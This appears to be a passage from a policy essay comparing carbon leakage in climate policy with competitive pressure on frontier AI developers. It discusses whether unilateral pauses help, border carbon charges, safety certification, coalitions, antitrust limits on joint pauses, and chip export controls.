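| You go slowly | 67.5 | 20 |
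| You rush | 50 | 35 |

Your country does best by doing whatever the other does. On these numbers, going slowly is worthwhile if there is more than about a 46% chance that the other will too. But suppose each country thought the other's victory as bad as extinction, and valued survival at only 50 if neither rushed. Each would then do better by rushing whatever the other did, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. So how much rivals fear each other's victory can matter as much as how dangerous they think the technology is.

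In a stag hunt, showing restraint first helps if it convinces others that you will go slowly. They have to be able to see that restraint, and outsiders could hardly verify the pauses of 2026. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Carlsmith warns that expecting rivals to rush can be self-fulfilling, because each side then rushes to avoid being left behind, but also accepts that a rival who doesn't believe in the danger may rush whatever anyone else does.

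### The safer builder

A developer can also argue that it would build a less dangerous version of the technology than its rivals would. Few emitters can argue this, since even Norway's cleaner extraction doesn't reduce the emissions from burning the oil. With AI, a large part of the risk may depend on how careful the developer is. Rendall mentions the ecologist Garrett Hardin's broader worry that voluntary restraint gives more influence to people who ignore the norm. Amodei also hopes for what Anthropic calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy responsible practices once Anthropic shows they work.

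In Carlsmith's example, the safer builder lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, but only if it finishes first. Suppose developer A, the safer builder, has a 30% chance of winning and B would win otherwise. If A joins the race, the average risk falls to 57%. But if the extra competition makes both developers hurry and adds four percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the average risk is 61%, which is higher than if A had stayed out. Nobody has measured how much a safer developer's entry lowers the risk or how much the added competition raises it.

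Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that a company can set a good example from second place. These are good replies to the argument about setting an example, but they don't address the argument that the first system matters most.

Every developer can also claim to be the safest, and at most one is right. Rendall argues that a shared moral code can't have many exceptions, because others would struggle to tell when one applied. An exception for the safer developer has this problem. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has given up firm commitments and now relies on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic, though he respects the company for admitting it.

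Outside reviewers could test the claim, but Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only when a report on its most capable models leaves out important information or when its trust asks for a review.

### Thresholds and lost benefits

Every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to expected harm, so a country that closes a coal plant does some good even if it does nothing else. AI, by contrast, may become dangerous only when a system passes a threshold of ability. If so, delaying a system helps mainly if people use the extra time to prepare. A developer that waits six weeks and learns nothing does much less good than one that spends those weeks finding and fixing a serious flaw.

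Delaying AI also delays its benefits. Restricting fossil fuels can deprive people of benefits too, but solar panels can supply the same electricity as a coal plant, while there may be no substitute for a medicine that only advanced AI could discover. Carlsmith acknowledges this but still thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably hold back AI development a good deal.

Suppose that advanced AI would prevent two million deaths a year. A three-week delay would then lead to about 115,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by 0.0015 percentage points would save about as many lives on average. To offset the deaths from a ten-year delay, the chance of extinction would have to fall by a quarter of a percentage point. So anyone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility has good reason to accept a short delay, even if it helps only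 slightly. Someone who thinks the worst AI could do is help with an attack that kills a few thousand people may reasonably think even three weeks is too long.

A developer can't consistently claim both that rivals would fully replace its work and that its restraint would deprive the world of the benefits. If a rival would have an equivalent system the next day, patients would wait only one more day for any medicine the system helped develop. Amodei avoids this inconsistency by presenting lost benefits and authoritarian control as alternative outcomes.

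Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party took part. Any developer that cites its rivals as a reason not to pause should answer the same question. If it would stop once everyone else did, its rivals are the obstacle, and an agreement could remove it. If it would continue anyway, because it thinks the benefits are too great to postpone or that it can build the technology safely, it has to defend those claims directly. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei would oppose a full pause even if everyone took part, and asks him for a much better argument that Anthropic can build the technology safely.

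## What reduces leakage, and does AI have an equivalent?

A policy that changes what rivals can gain might help a developer that would hold back if they did too. Climate policy offers several models. Governments can charge for the carbon in imports, shield their own producers from part of the cost, bring more countries into the policy, or keep the extra fuel off the market.

### A charge at the border

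The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, or CBAM, makes importers pay for the carbon dioxide that foreign producers emit in making steel, cement and some other goods. It covers goods imported since January 2026. For each tonne of emissions the importer needs one certificate, whose price follows the EU's own permit price. While EU producers still receive some free permits, importers get a matching deduction:

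$$\text{charge} = (\text{emissions} - \text{deduction}) \times \text{certificate price}$$

Sandbag's *EU Steelmaking* (2026), a brief from a think tank that opposes slowing the phase-out of free permits, applies this to a tonne of Chinese hot-rolled coil, a common kind of sheet steel. Making it releases about 1.84 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2026 the importer deducts 97.5% of a benchmark of 1.168 tonnes and pays for the remaining 0.70 tonnes or so. At the first certificate price of €75.36, the charge is about €53 on steel that sells for around €600.

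On Sandbag's figures, a typical European blast furnace emits 1.30 tonnes and gets free permits for 1.23, so it pays only about €5. Most of the €48 difference arises because the Chinese steel is dirtier. About €7 would remain if the two were equally clean, because the benchmark for imports is lower than the European mill's allowance. This appears to conflict with the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2620* (2025), which states that the system should never favour EU goods over imports.

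An importer without verified data must use a default value, which is deliberately high. For the Chinese coil, this raises the charge from €53 to €162. IISD's *Navigating EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) estimates that the charge on Vietnamese flat-rolled steel under default values would be €87–150 a tonne, equivalent to a 12–22% tariff. Most exporters would pay much less if they proved their actual emissions, so they have good reason to measure them.

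The certificate price has since risen to €82.32 for the third quarter, according to SteelOrbis' *EU CBAM certificate price rises to €82.32 for Q3 2026* (2026), and the charge on the Chinese coil is now about €58. No importer has paid yet, because certificates don't go on sale until February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) gives 30 September 2027 as the first deadline for handing them in. It is too early to measure how well the charge works, but in models, leakage rates are about nine percentage points lower with measures against leakage.

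The charge also leaves gaps. It covers steel but not a washing machine made of steel, so a manufacturer could avoid it by moving its factory abroad. SteelOrbis' *Iron and steel among main drivers of lower industrial emissions in 2025* reports that the Commission has proposed extending the charge to 180 such products from 2028. The charge doesn't help European mills that sell outside the EU, where their competitors pay nothing for carbon. A foreign company can send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, without reducing its total emissions. A border charge also can't stop people abroad from burning the fuel that Europeans no longer buy.

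The nearest equivalent in AI is a rule that nobody may sell a frontier model until it has passed a safety test. In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the United States regulate these models the way its aviation authority regulates aeroplanes. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A developer that delayed a release to finish its safety work would then be less likely to lose customers to a rival that had skipped that work. Similarly, a border charge stops a foreign mill from undercutting a domestic mill that pays for its carbon emissions.

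However, a rule about sales doesn't cover a model that its developer uses only in-house. That model can write software or help design its successor, and the developer can sell the results. This is a more serious form of the washing machine problem, because most of the danger from a new model may arise before anyone sells anything. One country's rule also can't stop a developer from selling an untested model in other countries. If a developer publishes a model's weights, officials have no customs post at which to check them.

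Certification also depends on who does the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require CAISI, an American government body, to evaluate models before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. CAISI's staff and tools would therefore limit how effective the requirement could be. An importer who fails to prove a mill's emissions pays more, but under this framework a developer could benefit if testing ran past the deadline.

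### Shielding the producer from the cost

Before the border charge, the EU mainly used free permits to prevent leakage. A steelmaker gets them in proportion to its output. Without the 2.5% reduction for 2026, the European blast furnace above would pay for less than 3% of its emissions. It would have little reason to close, but the price of steel would hardly rise, so its customers would have little reason to use less.

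Free permits can also weaken the incentive to change technology. Sandbag estimates that a mill that replaced its blast furnace with an electric furnace melting scrap would emit about 1.19 tonnes less for each tonne of steel. If the mill had to buy all its permits, it would save €89 per tonne of steel. But electric furnaces get far fewer free permits, so the mill would also lose permits worth €81 and gain only €8. The result depends on the allocation rules. Steel made with hydrogen keeps a generous allocation, and Sandbag estimates that its producer would have spare permits worth €144 a tonne.

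A government could try to shield a cautious AI developer in a similar way, but it would have to choose carefully what to subsidize. Free permits make some sense for steel because governments want steel to be produced without the carbon emissions. A subsidy for each new frontier model would reward developers for making the very models that a restrained developer gives up.

Paying a developer to wait has a different problem, because the developer could be paid for a delay it didn't choose. If the government offered to cover the $300 million cost of a six-week delay, a developer whose chips arrived six weeks late could call that restraint and collect the money. Paying for something outsiders can check, such as published safety research, would be safer, as would reserving some government contracts for developers that meet a high standard. European aid for electricity costs is a partial model,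 since recipients must reinvest some of it in reducing their carbon footprint.

Protection from lawsuits would also cushion companies, and like free permits, it could weaken their incentive to do better. Amodei opposes it and wants companies to remain liable for their own carelessness.

The largest developers may not need financial help. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November, even though it had mentioned the delay in its October S-1 filing. A smaller company might find it harder to survive six weeks without a new product, but its restraint is also less likely to matter.

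### Getting more rivals to join

A larger coalition leaves fewer places for emissions to move to. China is the most important partner for the EU because it has many of the factories that would otherwise win Europe's orders. Adding China to the coalition therefore cut competitiveness leakage from 28% to 3% in the 2015 model by Paroussos and colleagues.

The difficulty is giving countries a reason to join. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club, whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive, so unlike the EU's border charge, it wouldn't depend on how much carbon was emitted in making the goods. If a country sells the club $500 billion of goods a year and bears the whole cost of a 3% tariff, it loses $15 billion a year, so it gains by joining if the carbon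 price would cost it less than that. In Nordhaus's model, coalitions without penalties achieve very little, but a small tariff can keep a large coalition together. The club still has to start out big enough for its tariff to matter to other countries, and they may retaliate.

A national law could create a coalition of AI developers at once, because it would bind them all. Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for such a law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists them as mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a waiting period, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. During the waiting period, which would last about 60 to 90 days unless a regulator extended it, a developer could not use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Authorities could also block training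 and internal use, which a rule covering only sales would leave unregulated.

Such a law could delay the world's first system with a given capability for longer than a single developer could. In the earlier example, a developer waited six weeks but delayed the first system by only three, because its lead was only three weeks. If all American developers wait six weeks and the Chinese ones are six months behind, the first system arrives six weeks later, unless a Chinese developer speeds up by more than 20 weeks in response. American developers could therefore achieve a great deal without China if the delay is short, but they would need China's participation for a delay of a year or more, because their lead would run out before then.

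Critics see this kind of law as a way for Anthropic to protect its position. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who in 2025 accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning that a market leader gets rules written in its own favour. It also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that real capture usually happens slowly and out of public view. Anthropic's framework would apply only to developers above high thresholds of computing power and size, which would spare small competitors the cost. The rules could still suit Anthropic better than its large competitors, depending on their details.

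A common objection to any national law is that it would give China the lead. Abiri (2025) replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules wouldn't secure a lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. But if Chinese developers catch up that fast, they could also soon overtake Americans who slow down. Abiri's more useful evidence here is a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions that regulation will drive an industry abroad, although AI developers may be more mobile than steel mills.

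OpenAI would rather start from a shared limit. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds, so that careful developers aren't at a disadvantage. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores on the measure OpenAI favours, where lower numbers mean a better model. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. A limit of 0.70 might therefore affect developers fairly soon.

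When Pachocki made the proposal, no other developer was reported to have accepted it. UA.News also points out that OpenAI doesn't explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The proposal resembles Nordhaus's club without the tariff, and his results suggest that such a club would either lose members or set a limit too loose to matter.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that six companies had agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how fast the companies may develop AI. The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks,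 according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). That may make a later agreement easier, but it isn't yet equivalent to China joining Europe's carbon policy.

### Why developers can't simply agree to pause

Competition law may prevent the leading developers from agreeing to slow down, even if they all want to. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that the Sherman Act, America's main competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal whatever the justification. An agreement to limit output is one of the clearest examples, and a joint pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

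A developer that pauses alone runs little risk of this kind, because it hasn't made an agreement with anyone. It may say that it hopes others will follow. The risk rises when competitors promise each other that they will stop. As a middle course, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would test the models and tell the developers when to pause. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict what another could sell.

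The law therefore discourages the features that would make a pause work. Developers would want firm commitments, notice of each other's test results, inspections and penalties for cheating, and a prosecutor could use all of these to prove they had an agreement. To prevent leakage, a group of companies has to stop its rivals from replacing the output it gives up, which is also what a cartel does. Governments don't face this obstacle when they negotiate a climate treaty, because these laws are aimed at businesses.

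Developers also can't count on safety as a defence. Felstead describes a case where an engineers' association banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a catastrophe that harmed people outside the market. But a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, so they may advise against an agreement that would eventually survive in court.

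The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance on safety agreements. A statute would do more, because companies that stop when the law requires it aren't conspiring. Amodei similarly says that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies. Such an exemption could let two developers agree to put off an expensive price war and call the agreement a safety measure.

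### Keeping supplies from rivals

In 2012, the economist Bård Harstad proposed a different way to stop leakage. A group of countries that wants to cut emissions should buy coal deposits in other countries and leave the coal in the ground. It needs to buy only the deposits that foreign owners would otherwise open in response to the group's cuts.

Suppose that coal sells for $60 a tonne, and that the group plans to mine less, which would raise the price to $70. Foreign owners would then start mining deposits with costs between $60 and $70 a tonne. A deposit that costs $68 a tonne to mine would earn its owner only $2 a tonne, so it should be cheap to buy. Once the group has bought all the deposits in this range, the higher price no longer leads foreign owners to mine more. In the earlier formula for replacement by rivals, e is then zero, and so is leakage.

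Owners may hold out for a higher price once they know how much the group needs their deposit. Geologists might also find a new one. The host country might later take the deposit back and let somebody mine it, so the group would have to trust foreign governments for decades. The plan is still attractive in principle because the sellers gain too and have no reason to resist it.

American controls on the export of advanced chips also keep a rival from getting what it needs to expand. They would support a national slowdown much as Harstad's purchases would support a cut in mining. If a law made American developers train less, they would need fewer chips, and the controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to buy the chips they no longer needed. The controls would do much less for one American developer that held back alone, because its American rivals could still buy the chips it left.

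There is some evidence that the controls work, though no one has measured how far China would have got without them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, and Interconnects also describes Chinese developers as short of chips. The shortage matters for a pause because, in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the lead that an agreement requires falls by more than half if the follower has only a quarter of the leader's computing power. If Amodei's estimate of the American lead is right, that difference could determine whether a pause is possible.

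The main objection is that chips, unlike coal deposits, can be manufactured. The controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own, as SMIC did for Huawei. Scarcity also encourages developers to do more with the chips they have, much as a carbon price encourages cleaner furnaces. Their methods can then spread to everyone. Chinese companies can also smuggle chips or rent time on them in a third country. So the controls may slow China for some years and leave it less dependent on American suppliers afterwards.

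Export controls could also make it harder to bring China into an agreement. Harstad's group pays the owners of the coal, while export controls take something from China and offer nothing in return. Amodei wants to seek coordination with China while keeping the controls. That could work if China wanted relief from the controls badly enough to accept limits of its own, but the United States would then have to be willing to lift the controls. For now Amodei favours tightening them, and Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

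Protecting model weights cuts off another source of supply, since a thief who copies the weights of a withheld model can quickly undo the developer's restraint. According to UA.News, Anthropic is restricting access to its computing clusters and replacing outside software with its own. A developer can take these precautions without waiting for Congress or its rivals. But they protect only what that developer has built, and a rival can still reach the same capability later through its own research.

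A developer deciding today whether to delay a model has to take its rivals' likely response as given, but a government can alter that response by changing what those rivals may sell, train or buy. The current amount of leakage, in carbon or in AI, is therefore partly a result of existing policy and can't be a permanent reason against restraint. If Congress required every leading American developer to wait, none could justify going ahead by pointing to the others. They could still point to China, but that argument is much stronger against a two-year delay than a six-week one.
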